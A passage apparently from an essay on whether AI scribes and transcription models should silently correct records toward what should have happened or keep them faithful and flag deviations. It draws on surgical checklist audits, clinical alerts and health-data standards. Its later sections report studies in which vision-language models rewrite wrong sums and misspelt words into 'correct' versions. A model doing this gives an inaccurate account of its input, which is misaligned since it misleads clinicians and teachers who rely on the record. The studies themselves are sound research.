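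The results are worse for surgical safety checklists, which surgical teams are supposed to go through aloud before and after an operation. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, filmed 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen and compared the films with the checklists in the patients' electronic records, which a nurse ticks off. The films showed that teams completed 47% of the items, although 89% were recorded as completed.

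Silent actions again explain part of this gap. The researchers counted an item as done only if somebody said it aloud at the right stage, and they acknowledge that staff had checked the pulse oximeter and the anaesthesia machine without saying so. For those items, the ticks may be more accurate than the audio. The same explanation doesn't work for team introductions, which have to be spoken.

| Checklist item | Ticked in the record | Heard on film at the right stage | Possible in silence? |
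|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity (before anaesthesia) | 39 of 45 | 45 of 45 | No |
| Pulse oximeter check | 36 of 45 | 1 of 45 | Yes |
| Anaesthesia machine and medication check | 31 of 45 | 1 of 45 | Yes |
| Introduction of the team | 43 of 45 | 3 of 45 | No |
| Anaesthesia team's review of expected critical events | 40 of 45 | 10 of 45 | No |

For AI scribes too, silence in a recording is strong evidence that a doctor didn't warn a patient about a drug's side effects, but only weak evidence that she didn't look at his feet, which she could do without speaking. The fact that microphones miss some things therefore doesn't justify adding "risks discussed" to the note when the recording contains no such discussion.

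The pattern of ticks also suggests habit. In 31 of the 45 operations, nurses ticked 12 of the 15 first-stage items every time. Rennie, Soenens and colleagues (2026), in *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR*, found a similar gap in 212 blood-vessel procedures at a Belgian hospital, where teams reported completing 95.5% of items and video reviewers saw them complete 46.8%. In *Mining the Gap*, a commentary on that study, Turley and Brindle (2026) point out that in ordinary audits the person reporting compliance belongs to the team and may be under pressure to report good results.

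### Templates, exceptions and payment

Templates make false entries easy when they start with "normal" on every line of the examination section. The doctor has to delete the lines that aren't true, and a tired doctor will leave some of them in. If the section started empty, she would have to type something to claim an examination.

Charting by exception applies the same default across a whole ward, though the convention is at least open and saves time. It works when the ward has defined the standard and the nurse has made the checks, but the record is equally blank if she hasn't made them.

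Payment also gives doctors a motive to record more than they did. Of the 105 notes that Weiner and colleagues examined, 21 supported a higher bill than the recording did and 4 supported a lower one. Careless errors should have been split more evenly. Forty notes qualified for the second-highest of the usual billing levels, but only 23 recordings did. This doesn't prove that doctors were cheating, since an honest doctor who never edited a template designed around billing rules would produce notes skewed the same way.

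Doctors speak openly about these pressures. A cancer specialist told Guo and colleagues that billing requires notes on consent discussions to include far more detail than doctors naturally give patients: "list everything, just to be able to bill". A neurosurgeon has to show a certain number of weeks of physiotherapy before an insurer will approve an operation. Adding physiotherapy that the patient did makes the note more complete, but if the cancer specialist lists side effects she never mentioned, she is recording a conversation that didn't take place.

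English general practices also earn payments through indicators. Patient.info's *Audit of diabetes care* lists one worth four points for treating certain diabetes patients with statins. Its thresholds are 50% and 90%, so a practice earns more for each extra patient it records between those levels. A false statin entry would conflict with the prescription records, but a false entry for a foot examination usually wouldn't conflict with any other record.

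Local billing pressure may not be the whole explanation. Berdahl and colleagues watched each doctor work at two hospitals, partly to see whether such pressure changed their notes, and the doctors behaved much the same at both. Their consistency looks more like habit, although both hospitals belonged to one training programme. The researchers still recommended that payers stop rewarding long lists of symptoms and examinations.

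Doctors were therefore recording what should have happened before AI did, and a defender of norm-shaped notes could say that a scribe that writes the foot line is only doing the same. But this habit already misleads the next clinician, and a scribe makes it worse in one respect, because it can't remember, as a doctor could, that nobody looked. Most visits used to leave no account except the doctor's own, and a recording provides a second one. If software fills the gaps in the recording with what doctors usually do, hospitals lose their best chance yet to find out what doctors skip.

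### What each argument can justify

The arguments about judgement, repair and respectful language mostly justify changes of form. A scribe can write "melena" for "black stool", drop a false start or replace "claims" with "reports" without telling anyone, because the recording supports both wordings equally well. It can even correct "left" to "right" when the rest of the visit leaves no reasonable doubt, though a visible mark is worth adding because it takes little effort and a mistake could be dangerous.

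When the recording lacks a detail, the same arguments justify asking the clinician. She knows whether she looked at the patient's feet, which knee was swollen and whether she considered the risk of suicide without raising it. Her answer gives the scribe another source. A norm is useful here because it helps the scribe choose what to ask, while the answer still comes from her.

None of the arguments justifies changing a fact without saying so. The statistical argument comes closest, but it would fail even if compliance were better. If doctors examined feet in 99% of reviews, then when a doctor didn't mention the feet, there would be about a 98% chance that they had been examined, and the scribe would make only 10 false entries in 1,000 reviews. But those 10 patients would be the only ones who needed somebody to notice that their feet hadn't been examined.

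Asking doctors takes time and may not prevent false entries. In the original example, the scribe would ask 460 questions over 1,000 reviews, which would take about 38 minutes at five seconds each. That is a small burden if the doctors stop to remember what happened. But if they learn to tap "yes" without thinking, the question becomes another template, and the record will show that a doctor confirmed the false entry.

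## The case for keeping the record and flagging the deviation

The third view is that a record should state what happened and flag any departure from what should have happened. The note records what the doctor did, and a flag shows what the guideline called for. In Anscombe's story, the detective would write "margarine" and add in the margin that the shopping list had butter on it. Anyone reading his record would know what was in the basket and that it differed from the shopping list, and could then send the shopper back or change the shopping list.

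Flagging a deviation leaves the record of the event unchanged, so someone who wants a record of only what happened has little to object to. The flag is useful because people are bad at noticing omissions. A diabetes review with no foot examination looks much like any other short note, and the next doctor will see the gap only if she remembers the guideline.

### How editors, trials and hospitals mark deviations

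The most familiar flag is "sic", Latin for "thus", which an editor puts in brackets after an error to show that it is in the original. If a letter-writer got the date of a battle wrong, an editor can print "the battle of 1816 [sic]". This keeps the writer's date and shows the reader that it is wrong, but doesn't give the right one.

The Text Encoding Initiative (TEI), a standard for marking up digital texts, lets a transcriber record both an error and its correction. The error goes in an element called *sic*, the right reading goes in one called *corr*, and a *choice* element wraps the pair. TEI's *Exemple*, a page of samples, pairs "date's" with "dates" in this way, and the Waterloo letter would pair 1816 with 1815. According to TEI's *Corrections and emendations*, a stylesheet (the instructions for displaying the file) can determine which reading appears, so a historian might see 1816 and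 a schoolchild 1815. But if the child's version has no mark on the date, the child is reading a silent correction, even though the file preserves the original date.

The Women Writers Project's *Errors in the original* treats identifying an error and correcting it as separate activities, with correction optional. This separation suits an AI scribe. If a doctor says "100 milligrams" of levothyroxine, a thyroid drug prescribed in micrograms, the scribe can mark the dose as doubtful and leave the correction to her.

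Errors in medical notes are often discovered after the doctor has signed them. The usual remedy is an addendum, which leaves the signed note unchanged and adds the doctor's name, the date and what she now knows. For clinical trials, ICH requires that changes to source records be traceable, leave the original entry readable and be explained if necessary. If a doctor realises on Thursday that Monday's note contains a foot examination she never did, she should say so in an addendum. A colleague who relied on the note on Wednesday can then still see what it said at the time.

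An addendum corrects a record that was wrong, whereas a trial's deviation log covers events that broke the protocol even though the record of them is right. Suppose a nurse takes a blood sample six hours after a dose when the protocol says four. The source record says six hours, and the log notes the difference and perhaps the reason, for instance that the patient was in a scanner. If the deviation is important, the investigator also has to try to prevent a repeat. ICH also allows for the trial's sponsor to spot a deviation and tell the investigator, so the log doesn't depend entirely on people reporting themselves. (Some AI developers have tried to get a similar log from AI agents, by training them to admit where they failed to follow instructions.)

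Hospital computer systems can store a separate entry for something that didn't happen. In *Resource Procedure*, part of HL7's FHIR standard for exchanging health data, every record of a procedure has a status, and the options include "completed", "not-done", "unknown" and "entered-in-error". The last would suit the false foot line, because it retracts the entry without erasing it. The format also has separate fields for when a procedure took place and when somebody first recorded it, so a late entry needn't look like a prompt one.

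Another field holds the reason for the status. HL7's sample reasons for not performing a procedure that "might otherwise be expected" include that it was unsuitable for the patient, that nobody offered it and that the patient refused. HL7's *QI-Core Implementation Guide*, which adapts FHIR for measuring the quality of care, gives the example of a patient who did not get compression devices, which squeeze the legs to prevent blood clots. The entry has the status "Not Done", a medical complication as the reason, and the time of recording. In an earlier version, the field for the time of treatment is marked absent because the treatment was "not-performed", so nobody has to invent a time.

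In this adaptation, HL7 makes the reason compulsory for every "not-done" entry. That helps a clinic find out why its doctors skip foot examinations, but it also makes a new kind of silent correction possible. A doctor who forgot the examination may choose "patient refused" because it looks better. She would then be correctly recording that the examination wasn't done but giving a false reason.

An AI scribe shouldn't write "not done" on its own, because the doctor may have examined the foot without mentioning it. It can write "foot examination: not stated in the recording", and the doctor can then fill in what happened. This is better than a blank, which a reader used to charting by exception would take to mean "normal". Some police-report software similarly leaves marked gaps for the officer to fill.

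### A program that vetoes edits

These formats help only if the writer leaves the deviation unchanged. Another approach is to let a model make its changes and have a second program undo the bad ones. *Rewrite, Then Veto* (Fonseca Cacho, 2026) introduces such a program, EditVeto, for old newspapers and books that libraries have scanned and converted to text. Language models can repair scanning errors, but they also change words that were already right, even when prompted to keep the historical spelling.

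EditVeto lines up the model's rewrite with the scanned text and splits the differences into blocks. A small model then estimates how likely each edit is to help, and EditVeto restores the scanned text wherever an edit scores below a threshold. In the test documents, about 2.3% of characters were wrong before any correction. One large model reduced this to 1.5%, and the veto reduced it to 1.1%. The veto improved the output of all five models in the main test.

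EditVeto raised the error rate of the winning entry in a recent competition from 0.50% to 0.65%. Most of that system's edits were right, so most of the edits that EditVeto undid were right too. A veto therefore has to suit the system it checks, and a clinic that upgraded its scribe without adjusting the veto could end up with worse notes.

EditVeto also needs an original text to restore, and a clinical note has none because the scribe composes it from a conversation. A veto for scribes would have to compare each line of the draft with the transcript and replace an unsupported "feet examined, normal" with "not stated". It should also show the doctor what it removed, in case the line was true.

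### Four versions of the foot note

The table shows four possible notes from the diabetes review in which the doctor never looks at the patient's feet. In the last one, a prompt appears before the patient leaves, so the visit itself goes differently.

| Version | Note | Who sees a flag, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Silently corrected | "Blood sugar above target. New tablet started. Feet examined, normal." | Nobody |
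| Bare faithful | "Blood sugar above target. New tablet started." | Nobody |
| Faithful with a flag | "Blood sugar above target. New tablet started. Foot examination: not stated in the recording." Beside the note: "The yearly review includes a foot examination. Did you do one?" | The doctor, when she reviews the draft after the visit |
| Faithful after a question | "Blood sugar above target. New tablet started. Feet examined: skin intact, reduced feeling in left big toe. Referred to podiatry." | The doctor, while the patient is still in the room |

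In the third version, the doctor answers "no", and the line becomes "feet not examined". The next clinician can see this, and the clinic can invite the patient back. In the fourth version, the doctor asks the patient to take her shoes off and finds a problem that "normal" would have hidden. If the doctor has no time for that, she can answer "not done, book a foot check", and the note is still accurate.

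### Why a prompt has to come early

A prompt during the visit can change what the doctor does if she sees it in time, whereas an edit made after the patient has gone home changes only the note, though it may lead to another appointment.

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, built AI Consult, a program that uses an OpenAI model to check the notes clinicians type during a visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes how Penda first ran the check only when a patient moved on to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and felt awkward about taking it back. Penda changed the program to run whenever the clinician leaves a field such as the diagnosis or the medications. It shows a green tick if there is no concern, a yellow bell that the clinician may open or ignore, or a red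 pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing. Some clinicians usually wrote their notes after the patient had left, so Penda coached them to write during the visit.

One clinician, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that she referred a child to a specialist after the tool's check. "That child would have just gone home," she said. The specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment.

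The larger studies had more mixed results. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent doctors who read a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 103 of Penda's clinicians, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Reviewers again preferred the notes written with the tool, including the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the result favoured the tool but was not statistically significant.

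A Nigerian experiment shows more directly how notes can improve without the care improving. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers saw a patient, wrote a care plan and then revised it after feedback from a language model. They changed their prescriptions in 54% of cases. A physician examined the same patient separately and later rated both plans without knowing which was which. Academic doctors who had only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement.

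That experiment tested advice about treatment, and the health workers' plans never reached the patients, so it doesn't show that a foot prompt would fail. But it gives people who favour flags a reason to worry. A doctor who sees "no foot examination recorded" can examine the feet or just type "normal", and a program that reads only her note will accept it either way. A better prompt would ask for something she can't easily supply without examining the feet, such as the number of places on each foot where the patient felt the touch of a nylon thread.

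### Alert fatigue

Hospitals have long used computer warnings, especially about prescriptions, and doctors dismiss most of them. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled the available studies and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of warnings about drug interactions. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of various medication alerts and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%.

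In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29.4% and 100% of these overrides appropriate, often because the patient had taken the drug before without trouble. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* (2022), reviewers found only 28 of 382 medication alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant, but the researchers had chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) notes that an override may reflect a duplicate message or a known exception, so a high override rate doesn't prove that staff are tired or careless.

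People who see false alerts can start to dismiss true ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how clinicians can get into the habit of overriding alerts and so miss the warnings that could prevent harm.

Guideline alerts are more like the foot flag than drug warnings are. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) covers an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times out of 1,243 (59.6%). The reason they chose most often was that they planned to recheck the blood pressure, a reasonable response to a high reading.

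### How many flags would be right

Even a fairly good detector can produce more false flags than true ones if deviations are uncommon. Suppose 50 of 1,000 notes contain a deviation, and the detector finds 70% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other notes. It raises 35 true flags (0.70 × 50) and about 48 false ones (0.05 × 950 = 47.5). The share of flags that are right is

35 / (35 + 47.5) ≈ 42%.

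The doctor would see a flag on about one note in 12, and more than half of these flags would be wrong. The table shows what happens if we change one assumption at a time.

| Situation | True flags | False flags | Share right | Deviations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 35 | 48 | 42% | 15 |
| Detector finds every deviation | 50 | 48 | 51% | 0 |
| Detector wrongly flags 1% instead of 5% | 35 | 10 | 79% | 15 |
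| 10 notes contain a deviation instead of 50 | 7 | 50 | 12% | 3 |
| 200 notes contain a deviation instead of 50 | 140 | 40 | 78% | 60 |

Finding every deviation barely improves the share of flags that are correct, because most errors come from the 950 notes without a deviation. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% helps much more. A clinic should therefore start with norms that its staff often break and software can check reliably.

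If doctors dismissed these flags as often as they dismiss drug-interaction warnings, and dismissed correct and incorrect flags at the same rate, they would act on only 7 of the 35 correct ones. This assumption is pessimistic, since a doctor can usually remember whether she looked at a patient's feet. The 15 missed deviations also matter, because doctors who come to rely on the flags may assume that an unflagged note is complete.

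The wording of a flag affects how often it is wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 diabetes reviews, the recording contained nothing about feet in 460, and the doctor had skipped the examination in only 100 of those. The flag "foot examination missed" would be wrong 78% of the time, while "no foot examination heard" would always be true. Accurate wording doesn't reduce the number of interruptions, but it avoids falsely accusing the doctor of skipping an examination.

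Penda dealt with false alarms by limiting which problems triggered a red alert. According to Korom and colleagues, missing vital signs, such as temperature, triggered one because clinicians need them to make a diagnosis. Early versions also raised red alerts about gaps in the patient's history. These alerts were reasonable, but responding to all of them would have changed the clinicians' work too much, so Penda relaxed the threshold. Even then, in the first month, clinicians who could see the alerts left only slightly fewer red problems unresolved than clinicians whose alerts were hidden. The gap grew after Penda began coaching staff and tracking how they responded to alerts.

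### Lawsuits

Suppose software flags a missing foot examination in March, the doctor dismisses the flag, and in June the patient loses a toe to an infected ulcer. The patient's lawyer may be able to obtain a timestamped record of the flag and its dismissal. The jury would see this correct flag, but not the dozens of wrong ones that had led the doctor to dismiss flags out of habit.

A doctor who had a good reason for deviating is better off with the flag if she is sued. If she answered it with "podiatrist examined feet last week", the record contains an explanation she wrote before anyone knew the patient would be harmed. The insurer CRICO similarly advises doctors to record their reasons when they decide against a consultant's recommendation. A doctor who dismissed the flag without a reason is probably worse off than she would have been without it, and clinics may respond by switching flags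 off. There is little direct evidence on how often such flags affect the outcome of lawsuits.

A clinic could reduce the risk by keeping the doctor's answer in the note and deleting the prompt after she signs. It would need to adopt that rule in advance and apply it to every visit, because deleting a flag after a patient complains could look like destroying evidence. Under this rule, though, the clinic would lose the data it needs to find out which flags are usually wrong.

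### Surveillance of staff

Flags also let managers count each person's deviations. Penda's managers tracked a "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the final check still showed a red problem. They showed each clinician with the tool her own rate and how she ranked against her colleagues. Korom and colleagues present this as encouragement and report that, together with weekly coaching, it substantially reduced the rate. Clinicians also began to avoid triggering red alerts, and the share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study.

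Some of this was probably better care. But the rate measures how often a clinician's notes pass the software's checks, and a clinician who wants a low rate has to pass them even when the software is wrong. In the later trial, Agweyu and colleagues had experts review the advice in 1,000 red alerts. The experts rated 91.8% of it fully or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%, and the experts judged most of their decisions about whether to follow it unjustified. So Penda's managers had good reason to want clinicians to heed the alerts more, but a clinician who acted on all 1,000 would have followed about 42 pieces of bad advice.

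Ranking people also gives them a motive to falsify the record, which is what flags are meant to prevent. A clinic could show individual flags only to the clinician concerned and give managers only totals for each type of deviation. A manager who learns that half of all diabetes reviews lack a foot examination can act on that without a ranking. The drawback is that totals would also hide a single doctor who never does the examination.

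### Norms that are wrong or don't apply

A patient who has lost both feet doesn't need a foot examination, and flagging the missing examination would be absurd and possibly hurtful. Less obvious exceptions are common. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, some doctors explained that the patient couldn't tolerate the recommended drug, and others disagreed with the recommendation itself. Editors have a similar problem with old spellings, which is why the Women Writers Project warns that identifying an error requires a theory of what an error is.

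This objection is stronger against silent correction, which hides the exceptions, than against flagging. If a scribe flags an exception, the doctor can answer "not applicable", and enough of those answers give the clinic a reason to change the rule. Clinical trials have a formal version of this process. Under ICH's rules, an investigator who departs from the protocol to protect a patient from immediate danger reports the danger, what she did and any amendment she proposes, so the deviation can lead to a change in the protocol.

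A flag still implies that the doctor has something to explain, and a tired doctor may follow the guideline because that is quicker than explaining why she shouldn't. Clinics can reduce this pressure by making "not applicable" as easy to choose as "done", and by removing norms that doctors keep rejecting for good reasons.

### Choices for the designer

A flag inside the record stays there for the next clinician to see, and perhaps the patient, an insurer or a lawyer, while a flag beside the record can disappear once the doctor has dealt with it. It is probably best to use both. "Feet not examined today" belongs in the record because it is a fact about the visit that the next clinician needs. "The guideline recommends a yearly examination" can stay beside the record, because the guideline is available elsewhere and may change.

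The designer also has to choose which deviations to flag. A missing warning about a drug's side effects is a good candidate, because a recording can show whether the doctor gave it. A missing foot examination is a weaker candidate, but it is serious enough to justify a question before the patient leaves. The AI shouldn't flag small deviations that nobody would act on.

The doctor should be able to dismiss a flag, since she knows what happened, but dismissing it should never change the record. Asking her for a reason helps only if the reasons are informative. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that common answers such as "Will monitor" gave little insight into why doctors had overridden an alert. The scribe shouldn't be able to dismiss its own flags, and when an AI agent reports on its own work, only someone else should be able to dismiss its flags.

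Finally, the clinic has to decide whether to keep the recordings. Without them, nobody can later check whether a flag was right or find the 15 deviations the detector missed, so the clinic can't tell whether its false-alarm rate is 1% or 5%. But a recording also contains everything else the patient said, and some patients will speak less freely if they know the clinic keeps it. A clinic could delete most recordings soon after the doctor signs and, with the patients' consent, keep a small random sample for checking. The sample would be enough to measure the detector's errors, but not to settle a dispute about a visit outside it.

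## Do AI systems bend records toward what should have happened?

Flags, vetoes and stored recordings are only worth the trouble if AI systems do alter records to fit a norm. To show that they do, researchers have to find errors that match the "right" answer more often than careless errors would. Arithmetic allows the cleanest measurement, because every sum has one correct result and researchers can know exactly what is on the page.

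### Wrong sums

Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026), in *DiploMat*, asked AI models to transcribe handwritten equations such as 37 × 9 = 533, where the correct product is 333. A model that writes 333 has silently corrected the error, and a teacher who marks from the transcription will give a pupil credit for a wrong answer.

They tested vision-language models, which take images and text and reply in text. To be certain what was on the page, they built each equation from the recorded pen strokes of one person who had contributed handwriting to a series of recognition competitions. Each false equation differs from a true one by one, two or three in a single digit. They call it a *repair* when a model transcribes the false equation as the true one.

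Some repairs are accidents, since a model that often misreads a 5 as a 3 will do so whether or not this corrects the sum. To estimate how many, Kawakatsu and Ishiyama replaced the operator in each equation with a handwritten triangle, so that the digits no longer formed a sum. They then counted how often each model mistook each digit for each other digit.

Suppose these counts show that a model reads a 5 correctly 97% of the time and as a 3 in 1% of cases, and that it reads each of the other five digits in 37 × 9 = 533 correctly 98% of the time. When it misreads this equation, the probability that it happens to write 37 × 9 = 333 is

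(0.98⁵ × 0.01) / (1 − 0.98⁵ × 0.97) ≈ 7%.

The top line is the chance that the model turns the 5 into a 3 and gets everything else right, and the bottom line is the chance that it gets at least one digit wrong. In 100 misreadings we would therefore expect about 7 repairs. If we saw 50, the ratio of observed to expected repairs would be nearly 7. (The real calculation covers only misreadings that keep the operator and the number of digits.)

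Before the models read the main set of equations, Kawakatsu and Ishiyama decided that the whole 95% interval for a model's ratio had to lie above 2 for at least eight of the ten open models, whose weights anyone can download. Nine models met this threshold. The researchers later applied the same threshold to three commercial models.

| Model | Repairs observed | Repairs expected | Ratio (95% interval) | Repairs as a share of readings of false equations | Cleared the bar |
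|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open models | 431 in total | 42 in total | 2.1 to 19.5, depending on the model | 0.9% to 8.0% | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 31 | 4.0 | 7.7 (3.7–15.3) | 3.4% | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 2.9 | 3.5 (0.8–7.5) | 1.1% | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 1.6 | 6.8 (2.1–28.1) | 1.2% | Yes |

The results for the commercial models are less certain than those for the open ones. Luna wrote only a third of the true equations as equations, so its transcriptions were erratic in other ways too. Sol misread too few equations for the test to detect much, so its result doesn't show that it never repairs them. Opus narrowly met the threshold, and Kawakatsu and Ishiyama added it after seeing the other results. Sol and Opus each copied about 94% of true equations exactly, but only 86% and 83% of false ones, respectively. Repairs account for only about one percentage point of that drop,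 so wrong sums seem to disrupt a model's reading in other ways too.

The main test is more convincing because an earlier one failed. The earlier test required at least four of five models to turn false equations into true ones more often than they misread true equations as false, and fewer than four did. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama then compared repairs with each model's own misreadings instead. Because choosing a new measure after a failure invites suspicion, they repeated the test on new equations, handwritten by people they had kept out of their pilot runs.

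Repairs are rare in absolute terms. If a fifth of a class's answers were wrong, the open models would turn between 2 and 16 of every 1,000 answers from wrong to right. But a repair leaves a sum that works, so a teacher or a program is less likely to notice it than an ordinary misreading, which usually leaves the sum wrong.

### The same digit, read two ways

Of the 431 repairs, 218 changed a digit that the same model had read correctly three times out of three when it saw the digits without the operator and equals sign. It would be hard to blame models for using the sum only when they couldn't tell whether a digit was a 5 or a 3, since a sensible human reader might do the same. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama also transcribed 60 of the false equations themselves. One got 53 right and the other 57, and none of their mistakes produced the true equation.

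One test put the same image of a handwritten digit at the end of two different equations. The digit made the first equation correct, but the second needed a different digit that models often confuse with it. All ten open models wrote that other digit more often when it would have made the equation correct, by between 2 and 29 percentage points. When the models were asked only which digit stood at the end, the difference shrank to between 0 and 4.4 points.

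Kawakatsu and Ishiyama then asked for both answers in one reply, the digit first and the equation second. For the model most prone to this, 13.7% of replies to the misleading equation gave the correct digit but then put the wrong one in the equation. The opposite pattern never exceeded 1.4%. When the equation came first, the digit line tended to repeat its mistake. The study did not test scribes, but if they behave the same way, a scribe might answer "no" when asked whether the doctor examined the feet and still write "feet examined" in the note.

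When told to copy typed equations exactly, no model corrected more than 0.7% of the false ones, and five corrected none, so the models can copy a wrong sum. The comparison with handwritten equations isn't quite fair, because the prompt for those didn't ask for an exact copy. But most models kept correcting handwritten equations even when told to copy them exactly.

Models were also selective about what they corrected. In one test, where the false digit was in the result, they wrote the correct result 543 times, compared with about 27 expected by accident, and never wrote the result of a different operation. They didn't correct false inequalities, such as a claim that 52 is less than 37, more often than misreading would predict. This may be because a sum has one right answer, while many different digits would make an inequality true. If so, the records most at risk are those where the norm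 is a specific, familiar entry, such as "feet examined, normal".

### What the remedies gained and cost

Kawakatsu and Ishiyama tried six remedies, including the obvious one of telling the model not to correct anything. They counted a model as fixed if it no longer met the threshold and its ratio had clearly fallen by more than half. They counted its accuracy as preserved if the share of true equations it transcribed exactly fell by no more than 5 percentage points.

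| Remedy | Models tested | Fixed | Kept accuracy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to copy exactly, even if the equation is wrong | 10 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Ask for one symbol at a time | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cut the image up and show each symbol alone | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Train further on 3,000 sums, with the written digits as the answers | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| The same, plus 3,000 general mathematical expressions | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
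| Block the model's internal access to the numbers before the equals sign | 7 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The instruction reduced repairs in all ten models, but by very different amounts. Gemma-4-12B went from repairing 6.8% of false equations to repairing none, and lost only one point of accuracy. Qwen3.8-27B went from 4.6% to 3.0%, and its ratio didn't improve. Six of the ten models still met the threshold. Anyone who relies on such an instruction therefore needs to test it on the model they use.

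Showing a model each symbol alone prevents it from correcting the sum, but also removes the context that helps it read untidy handwriting. Accuracy on true equations fell by 24 to 85 points. The same context produces both the good guesses and the silent corrections, so it is hard to remove the corrections without losing the good guesses.

After extra training on sums, the models stayed as accurate on sums but became 15 to 24 points worse at transcribing other mathematics. Adding general expressions to the training removed this loss. None of the three models then passed the threshold, repairs fell by 3 to 6 points, and transcription improved on both true sums and general expressions. The table lists zero fixes for this method because the data weren't sufficient to confirm that the ratios had halved, but it looks like the most promising of the six.

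The wording of a question also matters. When Gemma-4-12B was asked what number the student wrote as the answer, it gave the correct result instead of the written one in 8.2% of its answers. It never made this substitution in a later run, when it was asked to copy the number even if it was wrong. It may have taken the first question as a request for the answer the student should have given. A clinic that asks its scribe for "the examination findings" could cause the same misunderstanding.

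### Scans and photographs

All these results come from clean images. When Kawakatsu and Ishiyama made the images look like poor scans, seven of the ten models met the threshold, one short of the eight they had required, and total repairs fell from 431 to 235. Worse images also produced fewer misreadings that kept the form of an equation, so it isn't clear whether the models made fewer corrections or the corrections became harder to detect.

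Photographs of longer solutions gave higher figures. For *Can Vision-Language Models Evaluate Handwritten Math?*, Nath, Bathina and colleagues (2025) had 43 people copy out school mathematics solutions with planted errors and photograph the pages. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama had ten models transcribe 232 of these solutions, in which the planted error was one wrong number after an equals sign. Depending on the model, 7% to 32% of transcriptions contained the correct number instead. In total, the correct number appeared 1,040 times, and a different wrong number, just as far from the written one as the correct number was, appeared 3 times.

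That contrast is hard to explain as misreading. But Kawakatsu and Ishiyama had no correct versions of these pages in the same handwriting, so they couldn't measure each model's ordinary error rate, and the statistical test they had planned was unusable. The photograph results suggest that models correct real pages at least as often as clean ones, but they don't provide a ratio to compare.

### Misspelt words

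Correct spelling is a norm too. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, tested 15 systems on FaithC4, a set of 1,455 pages of printed text in English, Chinese and Korean. The researchers changed about 5% of the characters on each page. They shuffled the inner letters of some words, so that "standard" became "sdanartd", and replaced letters in others with similar-looking or random ones. The print stayed legible, and the right answer was the text as printed, including the alterations.

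Two traditional text-recognition programs, which have no language model to suggest more likely words, made some mistakes on the shuffled English words but never restored the original spelling. Google's Gemini-3-Flash never restored it either. Among the other systems, the share of errors on shuffled words that restored the original ranged from 1.7% for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 58.6% for olmOCR-2-7B, a model built for reading documents. It was 24.0% for GPT-5.4-mini.

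Lee and colleagues sometimes describe these figures as shares of all shuffled words, but they must be shares of errors, because none of the categories covers words that a system copied correctly. olmOCR-2-7B got only 4.8% of shuffled words wrong, so it restored roughly 2.8% of all shuffled words. InternVL3.5-4B restored a smaller share of the words it got wrong (46.4%), but it got 10.4% of shuffled words wrong, so it restored more overall, almost 5%.

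Gemini-3-Flash's result shows that a capable general-purpose model doesn't have to rewrite what it reads. Ordinary accuracy tests wouldn't have distinguished it from Qwen3.5-4B, since both got 0.35% of words wrong on unaltered English pages. On pages with shuffled words, restorations made up 27% of Qwen's errors on those words. Qwen also became six times as likely to get the unaltered words on these pages wrong, while Gemini's error rate on them barely changed.

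Models are most likely to correct errors that are close to the right answer. Lee and colleagues highlighted single words on a page and asked another model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to read them. It restored 4.9% of shuffled words and 6.0% of words with look-alike letters, but none of the words made of random letters. It restored one in ten shuffled six-letter words and none with eight letters or more. *DiploMat* reports a similar pattern in its sums. In one test, repairs were 19.1 times as common as expected when the written digit was one away from the correct one, and 12.5 times when it was three away. A small deviation that looks like a slip therefore seems more likely to be lost from a record than a large one. In medicine, a record could show the recommended dose when the actual dose was slightly higher.

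Lee and colleagues attribute the rewriting to a language prior, the expectation a model forms in training about which text is likely. They also warned two small models about typos and told them to fix nothing. This cut the extra errors on altered pages by roughly 30% to 50%, but the models made more mistakes on clean pages.

| Word errors | Clean pages | Pages with shuffled words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, ordinary prompt | 0.29% | 2.33% |
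| Qwen3-VL-4B, told not to correct | 0.66% | 1.73% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, ordinary prompt | 0.25% | 1.73% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, told not to correct | 0.34% | 1.38% |

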